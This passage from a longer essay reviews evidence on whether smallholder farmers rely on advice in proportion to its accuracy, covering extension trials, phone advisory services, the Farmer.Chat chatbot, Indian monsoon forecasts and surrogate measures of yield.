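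The trial also gives rare evidence on whether the right farmers followed the advice. Malawi's agriculture ministry recommends pit planting only for flat land. In the third year, farmers with flat land were 6.7 percentage points more likely to use it in villages with two well-connected trainees than in villages where agents had chosen the trainees. Farmers with only sloping land showed no such increase. People seem to have passed on the method without persuading those it did not suit. This is consistent with calibrated reliance, but the comparison does not show whether each farmer who dug pits gained from them.

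Waiting for a second opinion protects a farmer from one person's mistake, but not from a mistake both people make. In these villages, both trainees had learned pit planting from the same extension service.

### Watching a crop or growing it

Extension agents can also let farmers see the results for themselves. At a field day, farmers look at new techniques for one day but don't try them. The University of Illinois' *Data on Rural Farmers' Extension Learning Improves Technology Adoption* describes demonstration plots, where farmers lead the work and practise the methods for a whole season.

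In *How do farmers learn from extension services?*, Maertens, Michelson and Nourani (2021) compared demonstration plots with field days in Malawi, using a package of methods for improving the soil. Farmers who took part in a demonstration plot planned to adopt more of the package than farmers who were only invited to field days. The economists suggest that farmers learn in two stages. A farmer first forms an idea of how much a method could raise yields, mostly from her own experience and what she has seen locally, and then decides how much effort to spend on learning the details.

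If so, farmers will learn most about methods whose effects they can see. *Hands in the soil for tech adoption*, a University of Illinois summary, reports this pattern, especially among farmers who could afford the inputs and whose own plots resembled the demonstration plot. The seaweed farmers in Indonesia had likewise paid little attention to pod size, which they did not expect to matter.

The study measured what farmers planned to do, and plans often change when it is time to buy inputs. Assignment was also only partly random, so keener farmers may have joined the plots. An earlier version, *Learning about Integrated Soil Fertility Practices* (Maertens and Michelson, 2016), reported that farmers in villages invited to field days knew more and were more likely to plan to adopt the practices. A later 3ie brief on the evaluation, *Strengthening soil management practices and access to markets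 amongst smallholder farmers* (2020), instead credits the demonstration plots and warns that field days may achieve little unless organisers design them carefully.

### Advice by phone

A phone service can reach millions of farmers but cannot visit their fields. Fabregas, Kremer and Schilbach (2019), in *Realizing the potential of digital development*, argue that phones could bring sophisticated advice to small farmers, though the market alone is unlikely to supply it efficiently. They found an average yield gain of 4% across seven programmes in Asia and Africa.

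Shawn Cole and Nilesh Fernando ran one of the early trials, with cotton farmers in the Indian state of Gujarat. The farmers could call a hotline, record a question and hear an agronomist's answer. Cole and Fernando reported in 2021 that farmers wanted the service, trusted it and bought more of the inputs it recommended for cotton. But two years of data showed no systematic evidence of higher yields or profits, so the trial could not show whether the farmers were right to rely on the advice.

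The Odisha service, Ama Krushi, was a later and much larger version of the same idea. It makes weekly automated calls to rice farmers and has a hotline for questions. It adapts its advice a little. For example, it recommends flood-tolerant seed only for lower land and waits for enough rain before telling people to sow. When many farmers ask about the same pest, it sends advice to everyone in the area. This matters because only 4% of farmers with access asked a question in the first season.

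Cole and colleagues measured knowledge, practice and yield separately. They surveyed only the first 5,204 of the 13,675 farmers to join, and relied on satellite images for the rest.

| Outcome | First season | Second season |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge of recommended practices | +0.11 | Not measured |
| Use of practices that suit all rice farmers | +0.07 | +0.05 (could be chance) |
| Use of practices for farmers who transplant seedlings | +0.10 | +0.11 |

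*Effect of access to the service in standard deviations, from Cole and colleagues.*

These changes are small. An increase of 0.11 standard deviations would move a typical farmer from the 50th percentile to about the 54th. Effects on yield and profit were harder to detect. Survey yields rose by 1.74% over the two seasons. The profit estimate, which covers only the first season, ranges from a loss of about 1,500 rupees to a gain of about 2,100.

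Total harvests rose by about 4%, more than yields did, seemingly in part because farmers who had started with low yields planted more land. Someone who studied only yields would miss this kind of reliance, in which a farmer feels able to plant more land without following any particular recommendation more closely.

Farmers also answered fewer calls over time. Those who joined first picked up 55% of calls in their first season and 40% in their second. The season itself may explain some of the drop, since farmers new to the service that year picked up only 49%. The rest could be because farmers trusted the calls less or had heard the advice before.

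### The harvest seen from a satellite

A farmer who has received free advice for a year may tell a survey interviewer that she followed it, or that her harvest was good, partly out of politeness. Satellite measurements avoid this bias.

Cole and colleagues used satellite images to track how green each farmer's main rice plot was through the season. They trained a model to convert greenness into yield, using 1,247 measurements from plots where fieldworkers had cut and weighed a sample of the crop. The model's typical error was 1,194 kg per hectare, more than a third of the average yield. Random errors largely cancel out over thousands of plots, but the model also underestimated high yields and overestimated low ones, which would make any real effect look smaller.

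The survey and the satellite estimates both showed a small gain in the first season. In the second, the survey still showed a gain but the satellite estimates did not. The researchers think outdated plot boundaries explain the difference. They had mapped the plots by GPS before the first season, and by the second some farmers were planting different parts of their land. When the researchers recalculated the reported yields using the old plot sizes, the survey results matched the satellite estimates.

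This explanation is plausible, but it means that only farmers' own reports support the second season's gain. The satellite images also covered only the main plot, which was less than 15% of the average farmer's rice land. They were more useful for checking whether missed surveys had distorted the comparison. About a fifth of farmers missed each survey, and the images showed little sign of distortion. An independent measure was worth having because two of the four researchers work for PxD, which built the service, and a third sits on its board.

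The trial compared farmers who had access to advice with farmers who did not, so even a perfect measure of yield would not show whether farmers' reliance was calibrated. Higher yields would mean that following the advice was right on average, but some farmers may have followed recommendations that did not suit their land while others ignored good ones.

### How Farmer.Chat answers a question

Farmer.Chat is a chatbot from Digital Green, a non-profit that previously trained farmers with videos. *Farmer.Chat* (Singh, Wang'ombe and colleagues, 2024) explains how it works. Digital Green collects training manuals, research papers, government guidelines and videos that experts have vetted. Software splits this material into short passages and turns each into a list of numbers that represents its meaning. When a farmer asks a question, the software finds the passages closest in meaning, and a large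 language model writes an answer based on them. This method is called retrieval-augmented generation. The chatbot can also look up live information, such as a weather forecast.

A chatbot that bases its answers on vetted documents is less likely to invent a dose, but the documents can still be wrong. The Kenyan government's recommended package of seed and fertiliser, for example, lost money.

Farmers can send Digital Green's chatbot text, voice notes or photographs through WhatsApp, Telegram or an app. By late 2024 it had answered more than 300,000 questions from over 15,000 farmers in Kenya, India, Ethiopia and Nigeria. A Digital Green director quoted in Rural 21's *Testing AI advisory services* has since put the number of users at over a million.

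Some chatbot users pass its advice on to others. In Kenya they include extension agents, and lead farmers who each support 15 to 30 others. A farmer may therefore hear the chatbot's advice from a person she trusts and act on it without knowing where it came from. A good agent might catch an answer that does not suit the district, unless they are too busy to check it before reading it out.

### Ratings that come before the harvest

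Most of what is known about how farmers respond to Farmer.Chat comes from studies that Digital Green ran or helped run. All but one of the people who wrote the 2024 paper worked there, and the other worked at Microsoft Research. Their user studies involved more than 300 people in interviews, focus groups, surveys and usability tests. Participants found the chatbot practical and easy to use. The paper reports that it successfully answered over 75% of questions, though an answer could count as successful without increasing anyone's harvest.

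Users can also rate each answer with a thumb up or down, or with stars, and Digital Green uses the ratings to improve the content. This feedback is quick because farmers can give it without waiting for the harvest. In May, a farmer can tell whether an answer is clear, complete and in her own language, but not whether 50 kg was the right dose. A system that learns from her ratings will therefore get better at giving clear, complete answers in her language.

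60 Decibels' *Smallholder farmers are following AI recommendations* covers what farmers did with a chatbot's advice as well as whether they trusted it. The survey company worked with Digital Green to interview 450 Kenyan users, and 99% of them called the advice trustworthy. Interviewers had each farmer's last three questions, though not the answers, and asked whether she remembered the questions and what she had done as a result. About two thirds said they had acted on an answer. Of those, 80% described an action that at least partly matched the chatbot's recommendation.

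Checking what people said they did against the chatbot's records is better than asking whether they liked the chatbot. On these figures, roughly half of the users could describe an action that fitted the advice. But the interviews were with people who were using the app, so they probably missed farmers who had tried it and given up. Also, 87% said they had no good alternative, which may be a sound reason to follow advice of uncertain quality.

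The rate at which people follow advice doesn't show whether they follow the right advice. Suppose a chatbot gives farmers 100 recommendations, 80 better than what they would have done and 20 worse. If the farmers follow 80 of them, they may have followed all the better ones, or only 60 of those and all 20 of the worse ones.

| | Better recommendations followed | Worse recommendations followed | Total followed |
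|---|---|---|---|
| Farmers who can't tell them apart | 53 of 80 | 13 of 20 | 66 |
| Farmers who can tell them apart | 66 of 80 | 0 of 20 | 66 |

The survey figure would be 66% for both groups. A finding of near-universal trust has the same limitation. Only four or five farmers in the survey did not call the advice trustworthy, so if it had been bad for one in ten of the 450, at least 40 of those 45 must have called it trustworthy anyway.

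Digital Green and the International Food Policy Research Institute are testing the chatbot with farmers in India and Kenya. Rural 21 reports early observations that trust rises when the advice matches farmers' own experience and what other advisory services recommend. People in Lu and Yin's experiment also judged an AI by whether it agreed with them when they had no better information. The researchers in India and Kenya are also reviewing whether the chatbot's answers are technically accurate and collecting data on how its advice leads to action. If they linked the two, they could see whether farmers act more often on accurate answers than on inaccurate ones, which a satisfaction survey cannot show.

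### Three trials under way

Researchers have registered randomised trials of farm chatbots in Kenya, Ethiopia and Nigeria. The registry listed all three as ongoing in June 2026.

| | Kenya | Ethiopia | Nigeria |
|---|---|---|---|
| Villages | 600 | 317 | 240 |
| Farming households | 3,000 | About 2,600 | 1,680 |
| What differs between groups | Farmer.Chat, a motivational video, both or neither | Agents trained to use FarmerChat, agents also encouraged to sign up farmers, or neither | How the chatbot describes risk |
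| Planned end | March 2027 | January 2028 | December 2027 |

*Improving smallholder agriculture with generative AI* (Abate et al., 2025) describes the Kenyan trial, which covers two seasons in Nakuru County. The trial's main outcomes are farmers' use of advice, their knowledge and practices, and their control over decisions. Yields and income are secondary outcomes. If farmers change their practices and yields rise, relying on the chatbot will have helped them on average, but if yields do not rise, the cause could be poor advice, bad weather or a gain too small to detect. The researchers could also check whether farmers with a bad first harvest asked the chatbot fewer questions in the second season, though the registration does not list this comparison.

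*Leveraging the Transformational Potential of AI to Empower Small-Scale Farmers in Ethiopia* (Abate et al., 2026) describes an ongoing test of extension agents as go-betweens. In some villages only the agents learn to use the chatbot, while in others they also help farmers install it. The comparison could show whether farmers adopt more when advice comes only through an agent or when they can also ask the chatbot themselves. It will not show whether agents filter out bad answers unless someone records what they leave out.

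The Ethiopian researchers calculate that their trial can reliably detect an increase in fertiliser use of about 3.5 percentage points or more. Farm revenue would have to rise by about 21% to be detected as reliably, which is several times the average yield gain from earlier digital services. The trial could therefore easily show that farmers follow the chatbot's advice without showing whether they profit from it. One of its main outcomes is farmers' confidence in their decisions, which can rise whether or not the decisions improve, as it did among people whose AI agreed with them about re-arrests.

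The Nigerian trial comes closest to studying how people respond to uncertain results. In *AI Advisory, Risk Communication, and Investment under Uncertainty* (2026), Chamberlin, Gebrekidan and Oyinbo give every group a chatbot that advises maize growers on fertiliser. One group gets a recommended dose and a single estimate of the return. The chatbot also tells the other groups how the return could vary with the weather and prices. Some of these farmers also watch a short video about risk, and others play a game in which they invest in fertiliser, see what they earn, and learn to ask the chatbot how likely a loss is. In minutes, the game gives them some of the experience of good and bad luck that would otherwise take years to gain.

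Every group has a chatbot, so the trial cannot show whether having one is better than not having one. None of the three registrations mentions recording what farmers planned to do before they saw the advice, so the researchers may be unable to calculate how much weight farmers gave it.

The Nigerian trial measures trust in the advice, along with fertiliser use, yields and profit margins, but its registration does not say when farmers will be asked about trust. Answers collected before the harvest would show how farmers react to hearing about risk. In Karnataka, calls explaining that forecasts can fail left people slightly less trusting. Answers collected after the harvest would let the researchers compare farmers who lost money on fertiliser after their chatbot had warned them that this might happen with those who lost money after seeing only a single figure.

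## Whether reliance matches accuracy after many seasons

Farm chatbots are too new for anyone to have used one for ten harvests, but India's government issued its first monsoon forecast in 1886. A seasonal forecast, much like advice on fertiliser, brings only one result a year. If people eventually learn from such infrequent results how far to rely on an adviser, Indian farmers have had time to do so.

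### More spending where the forecast was better

Indian farmers have to spend money on ploughing, seed and fertiliser before they know how much rain the monsoon will bring. Around the end of June, the India Meteorological Department (IMD) forecasts how far rainfall from July to September will be above or below normal. Money spent at planting earns more in a wet season, so a farmer who believes a forecast of good rain should spend more.

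How much more depends on the forecast's skill. Rosenzweig and Udry (2014), in *Forecasting Profitability*, measured skill as the correlation (ρ) between the forecast and the rain that fell in each village. For a farmer with no other information,

change in expected rainfall = ρ × (*r* ÷ *f*) × change in forecast

where *r* and *f* are the standard deviations of rainfall and of the forecast. Suppose they are 30% and 5%. If ρ is 0.27, a forecast of 5% above normal should raise the rainfall she expects by about 8%. If ρ is zero, she should ignore the forecast.

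The economists had spending records from six villages for 2005 to 2011. The correlation was 0.27 in the four villages in Maharashtra and was not positive in the two in Andhra Pradesh. Comparing each farmer's spending between years, they found that farmers across the six villages spent 1.5% more at planting when the forecast was one percentage point higher. The response in Andhra Pradesh was less than a third as large as in Maharashtra and could be due to chance.

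A national survey of 2,219 farmers found a similar pattern. The average correlation was only 0.13, but farmers responded more strongly where it was higher. At a correlation of 0.43, farmers without irrigation spent about 9% more for each extra percentage point in the forecast. Farmers with irrigation responded less, which is appropriate because they depend less on rain.

In an earlier version, Rosenzweig and Udry (2013) wrote that farmers respond "not at all when there is no skill". The 2014 estimates support only the weaker claim that any response in those places was too small to detect. A later version, *Assessing the Benefits of Long-Run Weather Forecasting for the Rural Poor* (2019), reports that migration and rural wages also respond to the forecast where it is accurate. The spending figures include labour, so part of the extra spending could be higher pay for the same work.

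Calibrated reliance would produce this pattern, but farmers could respond more to better forecasts and still respond too much or too little everywhere. It is also unclear how following the forecast affected their risk. In both early versions, skilled forecasts raise average profits, but profits become more variable in the 2013 version and less variable in the 2014 version.

### Too few monsoons to learn from

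Farmers could hardly have worked out the forecast's skill from their own experience. It takes about 108 seasons to have the usual 80% chance of detecting a correlation of 0.27. A family that had kept records since 1886 would have had just about enough by 2005, but only if the forecast had stayed the same. IMD issued no separate regional forecasts from 1988 to 1998, changed its statistical methods in 2003 and 2007, and changed the regions in 2004.

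Farmers could not have learned much from their neighbours, because everyone in a district gets the same forecast and much the same monsoon. But they may have learned faster from ordinary weather reports, which could show them within a year or two whether their village's rain usually follows the rest of the region's. Where it seldom does, a regional forecast is of little use.

A seed dealer, a newspaper or an extension office may also learn where the forecast is useful and repeat it only there. A farmer who listened to them could then rely on it sensibly without knowing its record. Rosenzweig and Udry do not test this. They assume in their model that farmers know the forecast's skill, and they leave how farmers learn it to future research.

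The evidence is against another possible explanation, that farmers were following signs of their own, such as the weather in June. Where the forecast was good, it would have agreed with any reliable local signs, so farmers would have seemed to follow it even without hearing it. But when the economists added the actual July to September rainfall to their analysis of the six villages, rainfall did not help to predict spending, and the forecast still did. IMD also uses information that farmers are unlikely to have, such as snow cover in the Himalayas and conditions over the Indian Ocean.

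Regional differences are harder to rule out, because Maharashtra and Andhra Pradesh differ in many ways besides forecast skill. In the national survey, the link between skill and spending held after the economists controlled for irrigation, soil, farm size, rice growing and how much rainfall varies. They could not control for everything that might make farmers in one region more responsive, such as easier access to news or credit.

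The forecast's skill in a single village is uncertain because it is measured over only seven years of rainfall. A correlation of 0.27 has a 95% range of about −0.6 to 0.85. Rosenzweig and Udry accept that the differences in measured skill "could just be noise", though a strict test rejected the hypothesis that the forecast had no skill anywhere. Random errors in measured skill would normally hide a link with spending rather than create one, and the estimated link grew stronger when Rosenzweig and Udry corrected for these errors.

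The small number of forecasts is a more serious weakness. The six villages all received the same seven forecasts, and each farmer in the national survey appears only twice. The study makes it plausible that reliance can come to match accuracy over many seasons, but it doesn't show that farmers achieve this by comparing forecasts with results.

### A new forecast from a trusted name

In *Beliefs, forecasts, and investments*, Burlig, Jina and colleagues (2025) tested what farmers do with a seasonal forecast they have never used. In May 2022, they offered one to farmers in 100 villages in the Indian state of Telangana. Farmers in another 100 villages got nothing, and those in 50 more could get insurance against a late monsoon. The forecast predicted about 40 days ahead when the monsoon would arrive. An early monsoon gives crops a longer season, and the researchers estimate that one arriving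 three weeks late cuts cotton yields by at least 5%.

Since the farmers had no experience with the forecast, they needed other reasons to trust it. The economists worked with ICRISAT, a crop research institute that has been in Telangana for over 50 years and is well known there for its seed. They also told farmers that the forecast had been within a week of the true date in 37 of the past 50 years, including all of the last ten.

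This record is less impressive than it sounds. The method dates from 2016, so most of the 50 "forecasts" were calculations that researchers made afterwards from old data. The overall success rate was about 73%. A method with that rate has only a 4% chance of ten successes in a row, so the last ten years probably made it look better than it was. A reputation for good seed is also weak evidence that a monsoon forecast is accurate, though an institute like ICRISAT can check a forecast's record more easily than a farmer can. Every farmer who was offered the forecast heard about both the institute and the record, so the trial can't show which mattered more.

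Interviewers measured beliefs by asking each farmer to spread ten beans across periods of about two weeks, putting more beans on the periods when they thought the monsoon was more likely to start. Two weeks after the offer, farmers' estimates in the forecast villages were 26% closer to the date the rains began. Their average error was about seven days, compared with ten in the villages that got nothing.

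The forecast gave the right period, so when farmers' guesses moved 26% closer to the truth, they also moved 26% closer to the forecast. If everyone moved by the same fraction, the weight of advice was 0.26, or about 0.3 among the farmers who accepted the forecast. The formula for combining two estimates suggests a much higher weight. A forecast that is within a week 73% of the time has a typical error of about six days. If a farmer's own guess is typically off by ten days, the best weight on the forecast is about 0.7. If it is off by 20 days, which is how much the start of the monsoon varies in the area, the best weight is about 0.9.

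By that standard, the farmers under-relied on the forecast. But the standard assumes that the advertised record is accurate, and farmers had good reason to doubt that. Moving a quarter of the way towards an unfamiliar forecast seems a sensible start, provided they move further if it stays accurate. The published results cover only one season, so they can't show whether farmers would do that.

### An accurate forecast before a flood

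The forecast was for an average monsoon. This was bad news for farmers who had expected an early one and good news for those who had expected a late one, so the two groups should have responded in opposite ways.

| Change compared with similar farmers who got no forecast | Expected an early monsoon | Expected an average one | Expected a late one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Land planted | −22% | −3% | +21% |
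| Spending on the farm | −9% | −4% | +31% |
| Investment index (standard deviations) | −0.08 | +0.03 | +0.31 |
| Farm profit, all farmers | −$401 | −$119 | −$65 |
| Farm profit, farmers without flood losses | −$341 | −$96 | +$498 |

*Estimates from Burlig and colleagues. The index combines land, spending and whether a farmer grew a crop for sale. At the usual 5% standard, only the 22% fall in land, the 31% rise in spending and the 0.31 rise in the index are clearly different from zero.*

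Farmers who had expected a late monsoon responded differently to the forecast from those who had expected an early one, and the difference is very unlikely to be due to chance. The evidence that the first group invested more is stronger than the evidence that the second group invested less. An average across all the farmers would have hidden most of this difference, because the increases and decreases partly cancel out. A survey that asked only whether farmers invested more after a forecast could therefore miss much of their reliance on it.

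In early July, floods hit many of the villages. Farmers who had expected a late monsoon had followed an accurate forecast and planted and spent more, so they had more to lose. Their profits were no higher than those of similar farmers who got no forecast. Among the 46% of farmers who reported no flood losses, estimated profits for this group were about $500 higher, closer to what the economists had expected. But that difference could easily be due to chance, and the economists had not planned the comparison in advance. Across all the farmers offered the forecast, though, food consumption per person was 7% higher, and a broad index of economic well-being rose slightly.

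The farmers don't seem to have blamed the forecast for the flood. Their trust in it rose over the season, and those who suffered flood losses rated it 7.1 out of 10 on average, compared with 6.8 for the rest. Tanzanian farmers, by contrast, had been suspicious of good fertiliser. The difference is probably that a farmer can judge a monsoon forecast without using her harvest.

A correct forecast in an average year is only weak evidence of skill, because anyone who predicted the usual date would also have been right.

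### AI forecasts for 38 million farmers

The World Bank's *World Development Report 2026* (2026) credits these changes in Telangana to "an AI weather forecasting system". The forecast came from a statistical method developed at the Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research, which uses climate data from the preceding months to detect signs that the monsoon is about to begin. The World Bank counts statistical models as a kind of "predictive AI", which may explain the label. But the farmers were responding to a forecast backed by a respected local institute, so the trial is poor evidence of how people react to AI.

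In 2025, India's agriculture ministry sent about 38 million farmers in 13 states weekly text messages giving the chances that the monsoon would arrive in the coming weeks, based on forecasts made partly with AI. *Designing probabilistic AI monsoon forecasts to inform agricultural decision-making* (Aitken, Masiwal and colleagues, 2026) describes how the forecasts combined three models: AIFS, a European weather model that learns entirely from data; Google's NeuralGCM, which combines physics with machine learning; and a purely statistical model based on 124 years of Indian rainfall records.

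The statistical model represents what a sensible farmer already knows. By 26 June in one part of India, the monsoon has usually begun, so a table of past dates gives only a 9% chance that it will start in the following week. But a farmer who can see that it hasn't started should think the chance is much higher. The model removes the dates that have passed and spreads their probability over those that remain, which raises the figure to 42%. A forecast that is more accurate than the table but less accurate than this updated figure would leave a farmer who believed it worse off. The AI models alone did not beat the updated figure more than a week ahead. The combined forecast beat it up to four weeks ahead in tests on the years 2000 to 2024.

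In 2025 the monsoon reached mainland India on 24 May, eight days early, and then stalled for more than two weeks. Masiwal, Aitken and colleagues (2026) report in *Decision-oriented benchmarking to transform AI weather forecast access* that both AI models had predicted this pattern by 20 May. By one standard measure, the Brier score, the combined forecast was about 20% more accurate that year than the table of past dates, compared with 5 to 10% in earlier years. The margin grew because the table did unusually badly, while the forecast was about as accurate as usual.

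Despite its reach, the programme was a fairly small test of accuracy, covering 28 squares of land, each about 200 km across, in a single season. In seven squares, the rains that matter for planting had begun before any forecast went out. Messages continued until the weather service declared that the monsoon had arrived, so some farmers received forecasts of an event that had already happened. They may have counted these forecasts as errors, though the model was not at fault.

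Masiwal and colleagues also had few seasons to work with, because the AI models had been trained on most of the recent decades. That left about six seasons for a fair test, so the researchers also ran the models on weather data from 1965 to 1978, as if each season were still to come. A farmer can't replay old harvests with a new adviser. Testing one version of a model on old data also avoids the problem of an adviser that changes every few years, though weather data from before satellites are less reliable. Even with the extra years, the researchers could not say for certain which model was best.

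### How farmers responded

Human Progress' *AI could dramatically improve weather forecasting* reports that about a quarter of farmers said they had changed their plans because of the 2025 forecast. This figure is weak evidence of whether farmers' reliance matched the forecast's accuracy. Some farmers had already planned to sow at the right time, and others had less need to change because they had irrigation. Without a comparison group, nobody knows how many would have changed their plans anyway.

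One correct season can also raise trust quickly. *Pioneering AI-powered weather forecasting for 38 million Indian farmers*, by Precision Development, which helped run the programme, quotes a farmer who trusted the forecast more after it proved accurate and planned to rely on it. One correct answer to an ordinary yes-or-no question should have little effect on trust, but correctly predicting something unusual is stronger evidence of skill. Suppose a long pause happens one year in ten. A forecaster who predicted pauses at random at that rate would predict one in a pause year only 10% of the time. If a skilled forecaster would do so 60% of the time, a correct prediction should multiply the farmer's odds that the forecaster is skilled by six. According to the Innovation Commission, farmers had received no other forecast of the pause, so they could not have credited another source.

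However, the forecasting model may change. Evidence Action's *AI Access Initiative supports Telangana's AI weather advisory for farmers* describes a newer service that uses an AI-enabled model from three Indian government institutes. It gives probabilities up to four weeks ahead and covers more than 3,000 sub-districts in 16 states. A farmer who trusted this service because of the 2025 messages would be relying on the success of a different model.

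Aitken and colleagues argue that researchers should judge a forecast by whether farmers change their decisions, rather than by one season's yields or profits. For example, a farmer warned of a dry spell may be right to buy drought-tolerant seed, even if the rain comes and the seed yields less. This argument fits the Telangana results, where the flood hid much of the benefit of an accurate forecast. But it holds only if the probabilities are sound and farmers understand them. A persuasive forecast with no skill would also change decisions, so this measure can't replace checking the forecast against the weather.

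### What better forecasts leave uncertain

Ian Scoones, who studies farming and herding at the Institute of Development Studies in England, doubts that better prediction can solve problems like these. In his 2024 book *Navigating Uncertainty*, he distinguishes risk, where people know the odds, from uncertainty, where they don't. Better forecasts help with risk, but people also face events that nobody has predicted or can reliably assign a probability. Scoones argues that planning around predictions can give a false sense of control, and that people who live with uncertainty depend more on flexibility and help from one another.

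Telangana in 2022 is an example of what worries him. The forecast was right about the start of the monsoon but did not cover the flood. Farmers who took the forecast as a sign of a good season spent more just before the flood. The insurance in the same trial would not have helped, because it paid out only if the monsoon was late.

A forecast can be useful without removing uncertainty, as long as it doesn't tell everyone to do the same thing. Aitken and colleagues show that giving farmers reliable probabilities is better than reducing them to a yes or no. Suppose there is a 30% chance that the first rains will stop and the seedlings will die. A farmer whose family depends entirely on the crop may decide to wait, while one with a job in town may sow. The forecaster doesn't need to know either farmer's circumstances. Both farmers can also keep some money or seed in reserve for events the forecast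 doesn't cover.

This answers only part of the objection, because probabilities can be wrong too. Masiwal and colleagues found that the AI models were generally overconfident before correction. The combined forecast uses past seasons to correct for this, and its probabilities were also reliable for the seasons from 1965 to 1978. That is a reason to trust them if future seasons vary as past ones did, but a weaker one if the climate changes in ways that make old seasons a poor guide.

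## Evidence available before the harvest

The Busia farmer has one main harvest a year to judge the chatbot by, but she can get other evidence sooner, some of it before she uses any fertiliser. This evidence is all indirect, so it helps only if the early measurements predict how much maize she harvests in August, and they may not.

### Tests on past seasons

Researchers tested AI monsoon forecasts on weather from earlier decades. A developer can similarly test fertiliser advice on old field trials that compared several doses. The developer gives the chatbot only what a farmer would have known at top dressing, such as the soil, the seed and the rain so far, and notes the dose it recommends. The trial results then show roughly what that dose earned compared with the dose local farmers normally use.

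Old trials can provide results from more seasons than a farmer has used the chatbot. An archive may go back 20 years, and the developer can run the current version of the chatbot on every season in it.

A good score on old trials can still mislead. If the model was trained on those trials, the score shows only that it can reproduce its training data. The developer should therefore test it on whole seasons left out of training, because plots from one season share the same weather. Old trials may also have been better weeded than an ordinary farm. And a company that tries many versions and publishes the best score will probably overstate how accurate its model is. If it tested 20 versions that guessed at random on ten yes-or-no decisions each, the chance that at least one got eight or more right would be about two in three.

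Even an accurate test score leaves out much of what happens on a farm. Kpodo (2026) argues in *Beyond the model* that most tests of language models concentrate on accuracy, while language, ease of use and trust decide whether a farmer uses the advice. Correct advice can also do harm if the farmer misreads it, for example by taking a dose per hectare as a dose per acre.

She also can't use a published record to work out which recommendations to reject. As Fok and Weld point out, someone who relies on past performance alone can't be right more often than the more accurate of the two, the person or the AI. If she is right 65% of the time and always follows a chatbot that is right 70% of the time, she will be right 70% of the time. To do better, she needs evidence about the particular recommendation.

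### Early measurements

Greener leaves a few weeks after top dressing are a promising surrogate outcome, because plants short of nitrogen are pale and yield little grain. Doctors also use a surrogate when they judge a cancer treatment by tumour size, because survival takes years to measure.

One measurement rarely captures everything a treatment does. Athey, Chetty and colleagues (2025), in *The Surrogate Index*, combine several into a prediction of the final outcome. For fertiliser, a researcher would first take fields where someone had measured the crop in June and weighed the harvest in August, and fit a formula such as

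predicted harvest = *a* + *b* × greenness + *c* × plant height

The researcher would then measure the crop in a new trial, where some plots got the chatbot's dose and others got the farmers' own. The difference in average predicted harvest between the two groups estimates the effect of the chatbot's dose and is available in June.

The method rests on three assumptions. First, the two groups of plots must be comparable, which assigning each plot by coin toss ensures on average. Second, the link between June measurements and harvests must be the same in the new trial as in the old fields. Third, the dose must affect the harvest only through the measurements in the formula, an assumption called surrogacy. Once a plot's measurements are known, knowing its dose would then not help to predict its harvest.

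Athey and colleagues tried the method on a job-training programme in California for which they already had nine years of results. They set aside the long-term results for one site, Riverside, and predicted them from the first six quarters, using data from three other sites. The predicted effect on employment was close to the real one, and its standard error was 35% smaller. An index can be more precise than the outcome itself because it leaves out later luck unrelated to the treatment. For example, a hailstorm in July would add noise to a comparison of harvests but would not affect a prediction made in June.

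The method did somewhat less well in a broader test. Bernard, Lee and Wang (2023), in *Estimating long-term treatment effects without long-term outcome data*, applied it to nine trials of programmes such as cash grants and deworming, with results after 5 to 20 years. It underestimated positive effects by 0.05 standard deviations on average, and they suggest this was partly because the short-term data missed some of the ways the programmes worked. They suggest treating its estimates as a reasonable lower bound. That would be unsafe for fertiliser, because an index based on greenness can easily overestimate the benefit.

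Suppose that in past seasons each extra point of greenness was associated with 40 kg more maize per acre, and that a kilogram of fertiliser costs as much as 4 kg of maize. A trial compares the farmer's 20 kg of fertiliser with the chatbot's 50 kg, and the rain stops in July.

| Per acre | Farmer's dose | Chatbot's dose | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greenness in June (points) | 40 | 45 | +5 |
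| Harvest predicted in June | 800 kg | 1,000 kg | +200 kg |
| Cost of fertiliser, in maize | 80 kg | 200 kg | +120 kg |
| Predicted harvest after that cost | 720 kg | 800 kg | +80 kg |
| Actual harvest | 700 kg | 740 kg | +40 kg |
| Actual harvest after that cost | 620 kg | 540 kg | −80 kg |

*Invented figures.*

The chatbot's dose made the leaves greener, but the bigger plants also used up more of the water in the soil. In June, these plots look identical to one that reached 45 points because its soil is deep and holds water well, but that plot goes on filling its grain through the dry weeks. Greenness therefore doesn't capture the fertiliser's full effect, so surrogacy fails.

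The formula's estimates may also have been too high from the start. Farmers with green crops may weed more carefully, so some of the 40 kg per point may have come from weeding. *Nonparametric Jackknife Instrumental Variable Estimation* (2024) discusses hidden causes of this kind, which can make surrogate-based estimates too high. In the worst case, known as the surrogate paradox, the early measurement improves while the final outcome gets worse.

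Each part of this story has happened in wheat. *Evaluation of an intelligent artificial climate chamber for high-throughput crop phenotyping* reports greener, larger leaves at higher rates of nitrogen. In the field trial in *Characterization of the Wheat Leaf Metabolome during Grain Filling*, nitrogen beyond 200 kg per hectare raised the nitrogen content of the grain and straw but not the yield. *The intersection of nitrogen nutrition and water use in plants* describes "haying-off", in which vigorous early growth uses up soil water and a dry end to the season leaves large plants with little grain. Fifty kilograms of urea per acre supplies only about 57 kg of nitrogen per hectare, so in Busia a dry end to the season is a more likely problem than too much nitrogen.

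More measurements would help. Athey and colleagues give the example of clicks on an advertisement, which predict sales unless the advertisement is clickbait. Adding the time people spend on the seller's website removes some of the error, and adding soil moisture might do the same for greenness. They also propose building a library of indices that have matched long-term results in several studies. Until someone has checked an index for maize in this way, a company that converts greenness into sacks is guessing. Unchecked estimates are common elsewhere too. People interviewed for *Evaluating for the long term* (2026), a review of how companies run experiments, used "surrogate index" loosely for almost any short-run effect that they treated as an estimate of the long-run one.

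### Stated confidence

A chatbot could also state its confidence in each recommendation to the farmer. Its confidence is calibrated if it matches how often the chatbot is right. For example, of 100 recommendations given with 80% confidence, about 80 should be right. (Calibrated reliance, by contrast, describes the person who receives the advice.) Calibration alone is not enough, because a chatbot that is right 60% of the time and states 60% confidence every time is perfectly calibrated but doesn't help her tell good recommendations from bad ones.

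In an experiment by Fregosi, Vicente and colleagues (2026), *Too Sure for Our Own Good*, 184 people answered 20 hard logic puzzles, saw advice from a simulated AI, and could then change their answers. The advice was right half the time and came with high, medium or low confidence. It raised people's accuracy by 20 percentage points when right advice came with high confidence or wrong advice with low confidence, but by only 2 points when the confidence levels were reversed. By the researchers' measures, people's tendency to accept wrong advice was about three times as strong in the reversed condition as in the first, and their tendency to reject right advice was about twelve times as strong.

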